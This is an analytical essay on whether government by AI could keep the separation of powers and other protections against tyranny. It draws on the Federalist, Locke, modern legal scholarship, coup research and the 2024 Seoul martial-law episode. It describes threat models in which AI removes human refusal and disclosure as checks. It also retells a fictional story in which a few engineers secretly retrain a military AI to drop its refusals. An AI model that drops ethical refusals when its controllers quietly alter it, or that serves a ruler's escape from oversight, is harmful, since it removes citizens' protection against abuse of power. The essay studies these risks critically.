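# Can a society governed with AI protect individual sovereignty and resist tyranny as the American founders intended?

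## What was the American founding arrangement meant to protect, and how?

Delegates in Philadelphia drafted the United States Constitution in 1787, and the states ratified it over the next three years. Its supporters had recently fought a war against a king, and they wanted a national government that was strong enough to do its work but unable to become a second tyranny. They therefore divided power among a legislature, an executive and courts, between the nation and the states, and between officials and the citizens who vote and sit on juries. Much of what we know of their reasoning comes from *The Federalist*, a series of newspaper essays that James Madison, Alexander Hamilton and John Jay published under the name Publius in 1787 and 1788 to win support for ratification.

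The founders assumed that people would do the governing. An AI-governed society is one in which AI systems do much of the work of making, applying or enforcing public decisions, whether or not humans keep the final say. Whether the founders' protections could survive in such a society depends on what they were meant to protect and how each part of the design protected it.

### Tyranny and sovereignty

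In *Federalist, no. 47* (1788), Madison defined tyranny as the gathering of legislative, executive and judicial power in the same hands. The definition applies whether one person, a few or many hold that power, and whether they inherited it or were elected. By this definition, even an elected assembly is a tyranny if it makes the laws, enforces them and judges the cases.

The English philosopher John Locke had earlier defined tyranny by how rulers behave. In *The Second Treatise on Government* (1690), he described it as the use of power beyond what anyone has a right to, as when a ruler governs by his own will instead of the law and for his own advantage. Locke's test can identify a tyrant only after the abuse has begun. Madison's can be applied earlier, since anyone can see who holds which powers before the holder misuses them. A drawback of Madison's test is that it counts a kindly government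 with all three powers as tyrannical, but this seems acceptable because people under such a government have only its kindness to rely on.

Individual sovereignty is a person's authority over their own life, which government may limit only under laws that rest on the consent of the governed. The founders usually spoke instead of natural rights, which belong to people before any government exists, and of popular sovereignty, the idea that final political authority lies with the people as a whole. Locke comes close to stating the individual version. He begins with people in a "state of nature", with no government, where each is "absolute lord of his own person and possessions". They give this up because it is unsafe without a known law, an impartial judge, and enough force to carry out a just sentence. People consent to government to get these protections, and since nobody would agree to be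 worse off than before, Locke concludes that the consent has limits. Rulers must govern by published, standing laws, the same for rich and poor, and may not tax without the consent of the people or their deputies.

Locke holds that once people have joined a community, the majority binds them, because a community that waited for everyone to agree would never act. So a person who consents to be governed does not thereby consent to each law. The people keep a power to remove a legislature that betrays its trust, and Locke says that "The people shall be judge" of when that has happened.

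The Continental Congress used much the same argument in 1776. The *Declaration of Independence*, in the National Archives' transcription, claims unalienable rights to life, liberty and the pursuit of happiness. It says that governments exist to secure these rights, "deriving their just powers from the consent of the governed", and that the people may alter or abolish a government that destroys them.

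In *Chisholm v. Georgia* (1793), a citizen of South Carolina sued the state of Georgia in the Supreme Court, and Georgia refused to appear on the ground that nobody can sue a sovereign. John Jay, the first chief justice, called this a feudal idea. In Europe, he argued, the prince was sovereign and the people were his subjects, so a court could advise him but not command him. The Revolution had passed sovereignty to the American people, who were now "sovereigns without subjects" and had "none to govern but themselves", with governors as their agents. Jay concluded that a citizen who sued a state was nobody's inferior and that the state had to answer the suit. His colleague William Cushing added that the rights of states rest on the rights of individuals, and that government is useless if it does not secure individual rights.

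Jay called the citizens "joint-tenants in the sovereignty", a phrase from property law for people who own one thing together. Each citizen therefore holds a share in governing everyone, which is different from having a private domain that no law can enter. Individual sovereignty requires both this share in making the rules and rights that the rules may not override.

Not everyone accepted Jay's account. The Federal Judicial Center records a 4–1 vote, with Justice James Iredell dissenting, and vLex's *Chisholm v. Georgia* entry calls the majority's doctrine "ultra-nationalistic" because it made the people of the whole nation, not the states, the ultimate sovereigns. The states soon reversed the result by ratifying the Eleventh Amendment, which bars such suits from federal courts. A later editor of the Supreme Court's reports insisted that the people had adopted the Constitution state by state,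 not as one mass. The two sides disagreed about whether the sovereign people were those of the whole nation or of each state, but neither wanted to return sovereignty to the rulers.

### Dividing the powers of government

Separation of powers means giving the making, executing and judging of law to different bodies. The founders took it from the French writer Montesquieu, who set it out in *Of the Constitution of England*, a chapter of *The Spirit of Laws* (1748). He described political liberty there as a "tranquillity of mind" that comes from each person's sense of being safe. Government must be so arranged, in the words that Liberty Fund's *Montesquieu was fascinated by the liberty which was enjoyed in England* reprints, that "one man need not be afraid of another". (The philosopher Philip Pettit's idea of freedom from domination, that is, from another's uncontrolled power to interfere,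 even a power never used, is a modern relative.)

Montesquieu gave a separate reason against each merger of powers, and Madison quoted them all. If the lawmaker also executes the laws, he may write tyrannical laws in order to execute them tyrannically. A judge who is also the lawmaker has arbitrary control over life and liberty, because he can change the law to suit the case. And a judge with executive power can act with the violence of an oppressor. An official with all three powers who disliked a printer could write a rule against his pamphlets, send men to close his shop, and then hear his appeal. The printer would have no one else to hear his case. Separating the powers prevents this because the official must, at each step, persuade someone who does not work for him.

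Many readers in 1787 thought that the draft Constitution broke Montesquieu's rule. Teaching American History's *Federalist No. 47* page lists their objections: the legislature had some influence over executive power, the president had a part in legislation, and the president and the Senate together chose the judges. Madison answered that Montesquieu's own model, the British constitution, routinely mixed the branches. The king could veto laws and appointed the judges, and one house of Parliament tried impeachments. Madison also found that no American state constitution kept the branches wholly apart, even those that promised to. He concluded that the rule forbids only those who hold the whole of one power from exercising the whole of another.

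This reading of Montesquieu is convincing, but it is a weaker safeguard than it looks, because a government could combine a great deal of power before anyone held all the power of two branches.

Madison added an argument for mixing the branches' powers. In *The Federalist 48* (1788), he argued that separation cannot last unless the branches are blended enough for each to have some control over the others. This is the idea of checks and balances, which gives each branch some power to block or punish the others. Constituting America, a civic education group, complains that Americans now use this phrase as though it meant the same as separation of powers. Separation keeps a branch out of the others' business, and checks are limited exceptions that let it intervene at a few chosen points to stop something.

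Madison explained in *The Federalist 51* (1788) what would lead officials to use their checks on one another. Each branch needs a will of its own, so its members should have as little say as possible in choosing the members of the other branches, and should not depend on those branches for their pay. He made an exception for judges, because they need special qualifications and should be chosen in whatever way best secures those, and because permanent tenure soon ends their sense of dependence on whoever appointed them. Each official also needs both the constitutional means to resist and a personal motive for doing so, which is why Madison wrote that "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition." A senator who lets the president take over the Senate's work loses importance himself, so he should want to resist whether or not he cares about liberty. Written limits that nobody was willing to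 enforce were mere "parchment barriers", a phrase highlighted in the University of Louisville's *On the Separation of Powers and Checks and Balances*.

Madison worried here that tyranny would come through gradual encroachment, especially by the legislature, which he thought would naturally predominate in a republic. His remedy was to split it into two houses, elected differently and connected as little as possible. He also thought the executive, being weaker, needed strengthening. He considered an absolute veto but had doubts, because a president might lack the nerve to use it on ordinary occasions and might abuse it on extraordinary ones. The Constitution gives the president a veto that two-thirds of each house can override.

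Madison's view that Congress was more dangerous than the president has aged badly. *Don't Tread on Me*, an essay on AI and American democracy from the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, describes "decades of expanding presidential power", roughly the opposite of what he was guarding against. His mechanism doesn't depend on which branch is more dangerous, since officials' ambition can in principle lead them to resist a president as well as a Congress. But he had strengthened the presidency against Congress.

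### Dividing the society

A government with perfectly separate branches could still oppress people if most voters wanted it to. In *The Federalist 10* (1787), Madison treated this as a problem of faction. He defined a faction as a group of citizens, whether a majority or a minority, united by a passion or interest opposed to the rights of others or the lasting good of the community.

Removing the causes of faction would require either abolishing liberty, which Madison thought worse than faction itself, or giving everyone the same opinions and interests, which is impossible while people reason imperfectly and own different amounts of property. A constitution therefore has to control the effects of faction. Minority factions worried Madison less because the majority can vote them down. They may obstruct the government and convulse society, but they cannot carry out their violence through constitutional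 means. Majority factions are harder to control because voting puts them in power.

Madison's answer was to make the republic large. In a town of a hundred people, fifty-one who share a grudge are enough to oppress the rest, and they all know one another. A large republic has more kinds of people with more kinds of interests, so a majority is less likely to share an oppressive aim. If one does, its members have trouble discovering how many they are and acting together. People who know their purpose is unjust also distrust each other, and the distrust grows with the number who must agree. Madison thought representation would help too, because a large electorate is harder to fool and has more good candidates to choose from, though he conceded that schemers might win votes and then betray the voters.

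Under this argument, an oppressive majority is less likely but still possible. Part of the argument rests on how hard it was to communicate and organise across a large country, and that difficulty is not permanent. The quick dismissal of minority factions also assumes that a few people cannot run a government without the votes of the many.

The division between states and nation adds another barrier. In a single republic, the people give all their power to one government and rely on its internal divisions. In what Madison called the "compound republic of America", they first split power between two levels of government, then divide each level's share among branches. Madison called this a "double security" because the two levels control each other while each also controls itself. A group that captured the national government would still not control the thirteen state governments, with their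 own officials and courts. Madison also argued that the states help contain unrest, since a factious leader might stir up one state without stirring up the rest.

### What stayed in the hands of citizens

Madison called dependence on the people the "primary" control on government and everything else an auxiliary precaution. Elections maintain that dependence and keep rulers from coming to see themselves as a separate class with interests of their own. Locke had explained that when an assembly dissolves, its members go home and live under the laws they made, whereas a permanent assembly or an absolute monarch never has to. He also foresaw that a ruler could keep the form of election but evade this control by bribing representatives or managing the choice of candidates so that only his own people win. In Locke's view, such a ruler forfeits his authority.

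Juries guard against a government that punishes its opponents through the courts. The Declaration of Independence charged the king with depriving colonists of jury trials in many cases, shipping them overseas to be tried for "pretended offences", and using mock trials to protect his soldiers from punishment for murder. With a jury, officials who want to imprison someone must first convince ordinary residents who do not owe the government their jobs and who return to their own lives after the trial.

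The militia, ordinary citizens whom the states could call to arms, was meant to guard against rule by a professional army. The Declaration of Independence had objected to standing armies kept in peacetime without the legislatures' consent and to a military superior to the civil power. In *Federalist* 46, Madison estimated that armed citizens would far outnumber any army the national government could support.

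The Bill of Rights, the first ten amendments, which the states ratified in 1791, protects speech, religion and the home, among much else, and guarantees jury trial. It blocks a majority from using lawful procedures to take away something that no majority should be able to take. The last two amendments, which the editor of *Chisholm* quotes, guard against clever readings of the Constitution. Under the Ninth, a right's absence from the list does not prove that people lack it. The Tenth reserves to the states or the people the powers that the Constitution neither gives to the national government nor forbids to the states.

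### The case that the design was too weak

The Bill of Rights was added to the Constitution because of pressure from the Anti-Federalists, a loose group who opposed ratification or wanted to change the Constitution first. Constituting America notes that they agreed with Madison that separate powers were essential to liberty. They disagreed with him about what that required.

A New York essayist writing as Brutus argued that a republic as large and varied as the United States could not stay free. Its few representatives would not know the people they spoke for, the people would not trust them, and the government would need an army to enforce its laws. He also thought that Congress's broad power to pass "necessary and proper" laws would let it take over the states' powers, and that federal judges would be accountable to no one. George Mason, a Virginia delegate who refused to sign the Constitution,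 objected above all that it had no declaration of rights. He also thought the Senate was too close to the president, and warned that a president could hide his own guilt by pardoning people he had secretly incited to commit crimes.

Mason won his main point within four years. It is harder to say whether Brutus or Madison was right. Madison had a good reply on size. He argued that a single majority takes over most easily in a small republic, and he gave Rhode Island as an example. On the states, *Chisholm* seemed to vindicate Brutus, because only a few years after ratification national judges made a state answer a lawsuit on the theory that the people of the whole nation were sovereign. But the states then amended the Constitution to undo the ruling, which is the kind of resistance Madison had predicted. Brutus's deeper worry was that people would lose control of officials who governed them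 from far away, and no event of the 1790s could settle whether he was right about that.

### Whom the design excluded

When Jay wrote that Americans were sovereigns without subjects, he added an exception in brackets, "unless the African slaves among us may be so called". The first census, in 1790, counted nearly 700,000 enslaved people, a little under a fifth of the population. They had no share in that sovereignty. Women generally could not vote, and neither could many men without property. The Declaration of Independence says that all men are created equal, but it also calls Native Americans "merciless Indian Savages".

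Slavery showed that the design itself was flawed, as well as applied to too few people. A slaveholder made the rules on his land, enforced them and judged the person accused of breaking them. That is tyranny by Madison's definition, and it continued while the constitution's checks were working. Madison's argument about factions did not help the enslaved either, because he defined a faction by the harm it does to "other citizens" or to the community, and the law did not treat the enslaved as citizens. Some of the checks protected slavery. The division of power between states and nation let each state decide whether to allow it, and the Senate gave the slave states enough votes to block a national majority. Ending slavery took a civil war and the Thirteenth Amendment of 1865.

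The founders intended to stop anyone from holding uncontrolled power over citizens. The protection this gave people depended on whether they counted as citizens and whether they had the means to obstruct those in power. People with neither got very little from the separation of powers, so the founders' intention and the result need separate judgments.

### Three degrees of government by AI

AI can enter this arrangement at different depths. Take a woman with a back injury who applies for disability payments.

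At the first degree, AI advises officials. A system reads her medical file and estimates how likely she is to meet the legal test. A caseworker reviews the estimate and the file, then makes and signs the decision. Some American courts already use a program called COMPAS in a similar way, to inform sentencing and parole by forecasting whether a defendant will offend again. The Stimson Center argues that this in effect hands a life-altering judgment to proprietary software whose method outsiders can't examine, and it wants an identifiable human behind every such decision. That worry is reasonable for the first degree in general, because a caseworker who accepts every estimate is only signing decisions the system has made.

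At the second degree, AI carries out decisions. Legislators and agency heads still set the conditions, such as an income limit and a list of medical findings. The system checks the woman's records against them, approves or refuses the claim, sends the letter, and starts or stops payments. No official sees her case unless she appeals.

At the third degree, AI has the authority to decide. The agency tells the system to support people who cannot work and to stay within the budget. The system decides what "cannot work" means, changes the criteria when money runs short, rules on the applicant's claim, and hears her appeal. A government could well be at the first degree in its courts and at the third in its benefits office.

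The third case fits Madison's definition of tyranny, on the scale of one office, because the same system makes the rule, applies it and judges the dispute. It also conflicts with a limit Locke placed on legislatures. He argued that the people delegate the power to make laws to the legislature, which may not transfer it to anyone else. A legislature that let a system write the conditions for disability payments would be transferring that power, and the woman with the back injury could fairly question whether she, or anyone who represents her, had agreed to it.

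## Did the written limits hold power back, or the people who applied them?

Madison distrusted written limits on power, which he called "parchment barriers," because he had watched them fail in the states. Most early state constitutions set limits on each branch but relied on officials to observe them. In *Federalist No. 48*, he cited two states as proof that this did not work.

Virginia's constitution said that nobody should exercise the powers of more than one branch at a time. Yet Thomas Jefferson, a former governor, reported that the legislature often decided disputes that belonged in court and was getting used to directing the executive. The judges and the executive were poorly placed to object because they depended on the legislature for their pay, and some of them for their jobs. In Pennsylvania, an official body called the Council of Censors reviewed the government's record in 1783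 and 1784. It found that the legislature had passed many laws without first printing the bills for the public, violated the right to jury trial, and changed judges' salaries that the constitution had fixed. Madison blamed some of these abuses on the war and most on a badly designed government.

Madison wanted to give each branch the means and the motive to resist the others. But those means are also written rules. The Constitution gives the president a veto, for example, and Congress needs some reason to honour it.

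If the Constitution's text restrained officials, a government could hand its work to AI systems and preserve the protection by keeping the text. But if the restraint came from the people who applied the text, that government could follow every word of the Constitution and still lose most of what the founders wanted from it.

### Why the powerful obey

The legal scholar Daryl Levinson argues in *Parchment and Politics* (2011) that the usual answer, that courts enforce the Constitution, still doesn't explain why "people with money and guns ever submit to people armed only with gavels". He borrows the phrase from Matthew Stephenson.

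Levinson argues that Madison's design needs officials whose interests line up with the constitution's aims, and a stable arrangement for giving them power. In his view, Madison explained neither. Madison told Jefferson in a 1788 letter that if a rebellion alarmed both the public and the government, no written ban would stop them from suspending habeas corpus, the right to have a judge review one's imprisonment. But Madison never explained why the rules that create a Senate would survive the same alarm.

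Levinson argues that political structures can become entrenched, and more easily than rules about particular outcomes. A party that loses a vote in the Senate may expect to win there later, and it can't be sure that its rivals would accept a replacement for the Senate. In a response to Levinson, Josh Chafetz adds that some people obey because they think they ought to. He traces this to an Aristotelian idea, influential among the founders, that people have a moral obligation to accept their community's decisions.

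In *Separation of Parties, Not Powers* (2006), Levinson and Richard Pildes had already questioned whether officials have an interest in defending their own institutions. Madison had counted on ambition to make senators defend the Senate. But national parties formed within a decade of ratification, and a senator's career came to depend more on his party's success than on the Senate's standing. When one party holds the presidency and both houses of Congress, most members gain by helping the president. When different parties hold them, Congress and the president become rivals again, even though the constitutional text is the same.

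The record mostly fits this account. Democrats ran Congress and a Republican was president during the Watergate investigation, the Church Committee's 1975 inquiry into domestic spying and the Iran-Contra hearings, according to New America's *There is no separation of powers without divided government*. Opposing parties also controlled the House and the White House when Andrew Johnson and Bill Clinton were impeached, and both times Donald Trump was.

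Elinson (2023), in *Intraparty Conflict and the Separation of Powers*, objects that parties also fight internally. A divided party may refuse to pass its own president's programme, and a divided opposition may fail to restrain him. This is true, but dissent within a party is a limited check. In 2021, seven Republican senators voted to convict Trump at his second impeachment trial, but the vote still fell ten short of the two-thirds needed.

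Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule go further in *The Executive Unbound* (2010), which says near the start that Americans live "in an age after the separation of powers" (quoted in Healy's *Hail to the Tyrant*, 2011). On their account, modern emergencies move too fast for Congress, so it delegates, and judges hesitate to overrule a president in a crisis. Laws aimed at particular presidential powers, such as the War Powers Act of 1973, have become dead letters. But they also think that politics and public opinion still constrain presidents, and that the executive is "in some ways more constrained than ever before" (quoted in *Law & Liberty*'s review of the book).

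*Binding the Executive (by Law or by Politics)* (Huq 2012), one review of the book, begins with a White House meeting in September 2008, during the financial crisis. The episode poses a problem for both sides. Four days after the meeting, the House voted down the administration's $700 billion rescue bill, and the Treasury had to wait for Congress to pass a revised one. So even in a panic the president needed a statute to spend the money, but the one he got gave the Treasury very wide discretion over how to use it.

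Another reviewer, Mortenson, in *Law Matters, Even to the Executive*, starts from the fact that many constitutional rules work only if the people they bind comply voluntarily. To Posner and Vermeule, this suggests that law does little. But voluntary compliance often comes from an official who has read a legal opinion and won't sign the order, and he is obeying the law even though no court has forced him to.

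*The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of Law* (1997), by Barry Weingast, offers a way to reconcile the two views by modeling a constitution as a coordination problem among citizens. Suppose a ruler can seize 4 units of wealth from one of two groups of citizens, and resisting costs a group 1 unit (the numbers are only illustrative). If both groups resist, the ruler falls and the seizure fails. If only the victims resist, they lose 5 units instead of 4. So the victims will resist only if they expect help, but the other group, which has lost nothing yet, would have to spend 1 unit to help them. A ruler can exploit this by robbing one group and sharing the proceeds with the other.

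The other group may still help if it expects to be the next target and wants help in return. But both groups must agree on what counts as a violation, and people with different interests usually don't. In Weingast's account, a constitution helps by setting public limits, so each citizen can see when the ruler has broken them and knows that the others can see it too.

This seems to be the most convincing account of what written limits do. People can use the text to judge when to resist, and it gives them reason to expect that others will resist too, but it has no force of its own. It works only if the people who notice a violation can make trouble for whoever committed it.

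### The limits that nobody wrote down

In *Liberty by Design*, Jordan Fisher (2025) argues that government by people contains many such positions, and that constitutions rely on them without mentioning them. He calls them implicit guardrails, unwritten limits on power that exist because institutions are staffed by people, who can refuse, quit, leak or delay. If a country suspended its constitution tomorrow, he writes, most people would keep holding one another responsible and would try to restore it. If an illiberal society were given the same constitution, in his view, its judges would take bribes and its politicians would abuse their power unchecked.

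Fisher lists about thirty guardrails. Most of them belong under five headings.

Refusal includes soldiers who will not fire, police officers who decide not to enforce a law in a hard case, and employees who fear going to prison for following an illegal order. Fisher gives the example of Stanislav Petrov, who he says refused to launch Soviet nuclear weapons in 1983. Petrov was actually a duty officer at an early-warning centre who reported a satellite alarm as false. His story still supports Fisher's point, because Petrov used his own judgement where a procedure called for something else.

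Exit means that people can leave a project or never join it. An unjust project goes without the talented people who won't work on it, and a would-be tyrant who selects for loyalty often ends up with less capable helpers. People who leave also take their knowledge with them, which makes it harder for any one organisation to stay far ahead.

Leaders avoid some crimes because they fear an employee might tell a reporter or an oversight committee, and a conspiracy gets harder to keep secret as it grows. Fisher doubts that a committee could supervise a leader whose AI workers report only to him, because nobody would go around the chain of command to tell the committee what was happening.

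Managers who pass orders down slowly, officials with aims of their own, and the labour of enforcing every law or reading every message all slow a government down. This delay gives opponents time to organise. Fisher calculates that if AI let a government act ten times faster, a single four-year presidential term would amount to forty years in power.

The fifth heading is economic dependence: rulers need citizens to produce the wealth that they tax.

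Human discretion can also obstruct good government, though Fisher presents these guardrails almost entirely as protections. In 1957 the governor of Arkansas defied a federal court by using the state's National Guard to keep nine Black students out of a Little Rock high school. President Eisenhower enforced the students' rights by sending paratroopers, who obeyed him. For decades, white juries in the South acquitted men who had plainly murdered Black people. Discretion lets officials refuse a judge's orders as well as a tyrant's, so removing it would sometimes make people safer.

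Developers already train AI systems to refuse some requests, and Fisher addresses this in a short story set in the near future. A general complains that the military's AI keeps rejecting orders as unethical, and threatens the company that built it. The few employees with the necessary access retrain the system to obey, and nobody else notices. The story isn't evidence that this will happen, but it illustrates a real difference between refusal by AI and refusal by soldiers. A handful of people can make every copy of an AI stop refusing at once, which no general can do to an army overnight.

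### Madison's arithmetic

Madison (1788), in *The Federalist 46*, argued that the people could defeat a national government that became tyrannical. He expected resistance to begin without weapons. If that government overreached, citizens would show "repugnance and perhaps refusal to co-operate" with federal officers, state governors would disapprove, and state legislatures would create legal obstacles. If this failed, the states would write to one another and organise a common defence, as the colonies had done against Britain.

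He then supposed the worst case, in which the national government had raised the largest army it could and had its complete devotion. He estimated that no country could keep more than a hundredth of its population under arms, or one twenty-fifth of those able to fight. For the United States, this meant at most 25,000 to 30,000 soldiers. A militia of nearly half a million citizens, with officers from their own ranks, would outnumber them by between 17 and 20 to one.

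This calculation uses too low a population figure. An army of 30,000 at one soldier per hundred people implies 3 million inhabitants, but the 1790 census counted about 3.9 million, including enslaved people. With the census figure, the army could reach 39,000 and the ratio would fall to about 13 to one, which still supports Madison's conclusion.

Madison's estimate that a standing army can't exceed a hundredth of the population reflects a limit on labour. Soldiers eat and draw wages but don't farm, so a country with too many of them can't feed them. And since soldiers come from the same population as the militia, an oppressor can't enlarge the army without shrinking the militia.

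Better weapons weakened this argument long before AI did. The United States now has about 1.3 million people on active duty, roughly 0.4 percent of its population and well within Madison's limit, but nobody would conclude that civilians with rifles could defeat them. After the invention of tanks and aircraft, civilians were protected less by outnumbering the soldiers than by the government's need for soldiers who would agree to operate these weapons.

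Weapons that needed no crews would remove that protection as well. The size of an army would depend on money, factories and electricity. If 500 people supervised 30,000 armed machines, Madison's half million citizens would outnumber the supervisors by a thousand to one, but this would not help them because they would be fighting the machines.

No country today has an army that can operate without people. Drones still need operators, mechanics and people to supply them. So far, automation has reduced the number of people who have to agree before a government can use force. How dangerous this is depends on how much protection each additional person provides.

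### Two hundred people and two hundred copies

As a first estimate, suppose that an order needs k people to carry it out, that any one of them can stop it by refusing, and that each refuses independently with probability r. The probability that everyone complies and the order succeeds is then (1 − r)^k.

Suppose each person has a 2 percent chance of refusing an order (r = 0.02). An order that needs one person succeeds 98 percent of the time. An order that needs 34 people has about an even chance, and one that needs 200 has a probability of 0.98^200, or about 1.8 percent. An organisation can therefore be very unreliable for a tyrant even when almost everyone in it is obedient.

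Suppose 200 copies of one AI model did the work instead, and all responded to the order in the same way. Each copy would be as likely to refuse as each person was, but either all of them would refuse or none would. The order would therefore depend on one decision instead of 200, and it would succeed 98 percent of the time. Engineers call this correlated failure, which means that several safeguards fail at once because of a shared cause. To protect people as well as the 200 humans did, the AI would have to refuse about 98 percent of the time. That is possible, and an AI that reliably refused such orders would stop them everywhere. But that protection would depend entirely on one disposition and on whoever could alter it.

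The model overstates how well people resist, however, because people tend to follow one another. Suppose that on nine days out of ten the mood is compliant and each of the 200 refuses with probability 0.1 percent, while on the tenth day the mood is rebellious and each refuses with probability 19.1 percent. The average refusal rate is still 2 percent, but the order succeeds about 74 percent of the time instead of 1.8 percent, because on most days nobody refuses. A frightened or fanatical army is closer to the 200 copies than to the 200 independent people. The copies, in turn, may differ somewhat if they see different information.

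It also assumes that a single refusal is enough. If each of 200 people has a 2 percent chance of refusing, an average of four will refuse. A commander who can replace up to ten of them will still have the order carried out more than 99 percent of the time. One rifleman among many is easy to replace, so refusal is more powerful when it comes from someone who controls a step that nobody else can perform.

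Disclosure fits the model better, because one leak is usually enough to end a secret and replacing the leaker doesn't undo it. If 200 people know about a crime and each independently has a 2 percent chance of revealing it, the chance that it stays secret is again 1.8 percent.

### What happened when the orders came

*Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), by Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan, compares 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that tried to remove a government, expel an occupier or secede. The nonviolent campaigns succeeded about twice as often as the violent ones. Campaigns did much better when soldiers and police defected, and large nonviolent campaigns were more likely to prompt defections. One reason is that a soldier facing a large and varied crowd may well know somebody in it.

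Cause and effect are hard to separate here, since soldiers also abandon governments that are already losing. The pattern has also weakened, as Chenoweth reported in *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (2020) that only about a third of nonviolent campaigns had succeeded since 2010. Still, the data are good evidence that rulers have needed their security forces and could not always count on them.

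Naunihal Singh's *Seizing Power* (2014) explains why defections come in waves. Singh interviewed participants in Ghana's coups and concluded that a coup is a coordination game. Most officers care more about avoiding a battle with their own comrades than about which side deserves to win, so each tries to join the side he expects the others to join. Plotters therefore seize the radio station early and announce that they have already won, because the coup will succeed if enough officers believe them.

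Singh's account counts against assuming that each soldier acts on his own conscience. It also shows that a ruler would gain from using machines, because a human army can change sides within hours once its officers start to doubt one another. An AI force with singular loyalty (one openly built to obey a single leader) would have no such doubts to exploit.

South Korea is the best recent case. On the night of 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on television, and a military decree banned all political activity, including by the National Assembly. South Korea's constitution obliges the president to lift martial law if a majority of the Assembly demands it, so the outcome depended on whether the members could meet. Police blocked the gates, and some members climbed the fence. Special forces arrived by helicopter and broke in through the windows, while parliamentary staff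 piled up furniture and sprayed fire extinguishers at them. At about 1 a.m., the 190 members who had reached the chamber voted unanimously to demand an end to martial law. The soldiers withdrew, and Yoon agreed to lift it before dawn.

Colonel Kim Moon-sang of the Capital Defense Command testified that he had delayed the helicopters for a total of about forty minutes because nobody would tell him why they needed to enter restricted airspace. Colonel Cho Sung-hyun testified that his superior had ordered him to drag legislators out of the building, and that he had told the troops coming up behind him to wait at a bridge. Special forces commander Kwak Jong-keun testified that Yoon had phoned and ordered him to break down the doors and bring the legislators out. Yoon denied this. The soldiers did not drag anyone from the chamber.

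When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office in April 2025, it said the Assembly had been able to vote quickly because citizens resisted and soldiers and police carried out their duties half-heartedly.

The events of that night give some support to every theory of what enforces a constitution. Yoon's opponents already controlled the Assembly, as Levinson and Pildes would expect of a legislature that resists a president, but 18 of the 190 votes came from his own party. Because of the written rule, legislators also knew what to do and citizens knew where to gather, and after the vote no soldier could easily believe that his orders were lawful. This is close to what Weingast described. But the rule required a vote, and the members had time to hold it because of officers and citizens.

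Yoon's plan was also hasty, and a better-prepared one might have worked. Many people obeyed at first. Police closed the gates, and soldiers boarded the helicopters. Few officers refused outright, and most instead asked questions and went slowly. In the model's terms, the colonel in charge of the airspace mattered far more than any soldier at the windows, because the helicopters could not enter without his approval.

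An automated system might also have delayed the helicopters. If its instructions required a stated purpose for every flight, it would have held them up for as long as the colonel did, or longer. But someone with authority over the system could have changed those instructions with a single command, and Yoon's allies had no such control over the colonel.

### The people who obeyed

Fisher writes that soldiers will rarely agree to fire on civilians, especially their own. He gives no evidence for this, and there is a good deal against it.

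In May 1989 General Xu Qinxian refused to lead the Chinese army's 38th Group Army against the protesters in Beijing. His superiors replaced him, and his troops still went into the city. The army killed at least hundreds of people.

Christopher Browning's *Ordinary Men* (1992) is a history of Reserve Police Battalion 101, a German unit of about 500 mostly middle-aged men, few of them committed Nazis. In July 1942 they were ordered to shoot the Jewish women, children and old people of Józefów, a Polish village. Their commander, visibly upset, offered to excuse any of the older men who did not feel up to it. About a dozen stepped forward. Others dropped out after the shooting began, but Browning estimates that at least 80 percent of those assigned to shoot continued until they had killed about 1,500 people.

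A dozen men out of 500 is a refusal rate of 2.4 percent, slightly higher than the rate in the model. The massacre would almost certainly not have happened if a single refusal could have stopped it, but none could because the commander had hundreds of other men.

Stanley Milgram's experiments at Yale, described in *Obedience to Authority* (1974), suggest that obedience depends heavily on circumstances. An experimenter told volunteers to give another person electric shocks, which were fake. In one standard version, 26 of 40 continued to the highest voltage. When volunteers only helped with the procedure while someone else pressed the switch, 37 of 40 continued to the end. When two actors posing as fellow volunteers refused first, only 4 of 40 continued to the end. Later researchers have argued that some volunteers saw through the deception, so the exact figures are doubtful. But the overall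 pattern agrees with Browning and Singh: people obey more readily when their part is small and distant, and less readily when they see others refuse.

Most work in a large government consists of small tasks done far from the people they affect. A clerk who compiles a list of names never meets the people on it, so the human check on power was probably already weak in the office jobs that AI is likely to take over first.

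Disclosure has been a more reliable check on power than refusal. At My Lai in 1968, American soldiers killed several hundred Vietnamese villagers. A few soldiers refused to shoot, and Hugh Thompson, a helicopter pilot, landed between the troops and a group of villagers and had them flown to safety. Most of the others died. The Army reported a victory over enemy fighters, and that account stood for a year, until Ronald Ridenhour, a former soldier who had heard about the killings from men who were there, wrote to Congress and the Pentagon. He was too late to save anyone at My Lai, but he made it much harder for the Army to hide the killings.

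Human staff have protected people fairly well against an open seizure of power when the law was clear, the targets were fellow citizens, and some officials controlled steps that nobody else could perform. In Seoul, replacing the two colonels with machines might have kept the Assembly from voting in time. Human staff have protected despised minorities and foreigners badly, and replacing the riflemen of Battalion 101 with machines would have removed very little protection from the Jews of Józefów.

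## How could an elected president use AI to escape the checks?

Yoon's orders to the soldiers in Seoul were openly unlawful, which made it easier for them to stall. An American president could gain a great deal of power without giving any such order. In *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, Alan Rozenshtein (2025) argues that AI could free presidents from most of their checks while they stay within the law as courts now interpret it. Rozenshtein, a University of Minnesota law professor, worked on national security at the Justice Department and came away thinking that a lack of time, staff and information limits presidents more than the Constitution does. He expects AI to remove that limit.

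He describes five mechanisms. Four would expand a president's powers: lasting emergency powers, enforcement of the law against every violation, national-security systems that outsiders can't inspect, and government messages tailored to each voter. The fifth would let the president control how nearly three million federal employees use those powers. He thinks the AI of 2025 or the next few years could do all this.

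### Emergencies that do not end

Presidents claim some emergency powers directly from the Constitution and get others from Congress. Abraham Lincoln blockaded Southern ports and spent money that Congress had not authorised, claiming the power as commander in chief. Franklin Roosevelt closed every bank in March 1933 under a statute, the Trading with the Enemy Act. Courts have usually deferred to presidents in such cases, as the Supreme Court did when it upheld Lincoln's blockade.

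In Rozenshtein's view, emergency powers were limited in practice because emergencies were rare and ended. AI could give foreign attackers a cheap way to threaten the country constantly. In his example, an adversary uses AI to attack power grids and banks, and within hours the president invokes emergency statutes. Government systems start to monitor network traffic and screen financial transactions. The attack is over in two days, but the systems stay in place for the next emergency.

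The history is the weakest part of this argument. Rozenshtein himself counts more than 40 national emergencies still in force, so declared emergencies had stopped ending long before AI could have caused this. He is more convincing about monitoring systems, because they keep collecting records until someone switches them off, whereas an unused emergency declaration does little harm.

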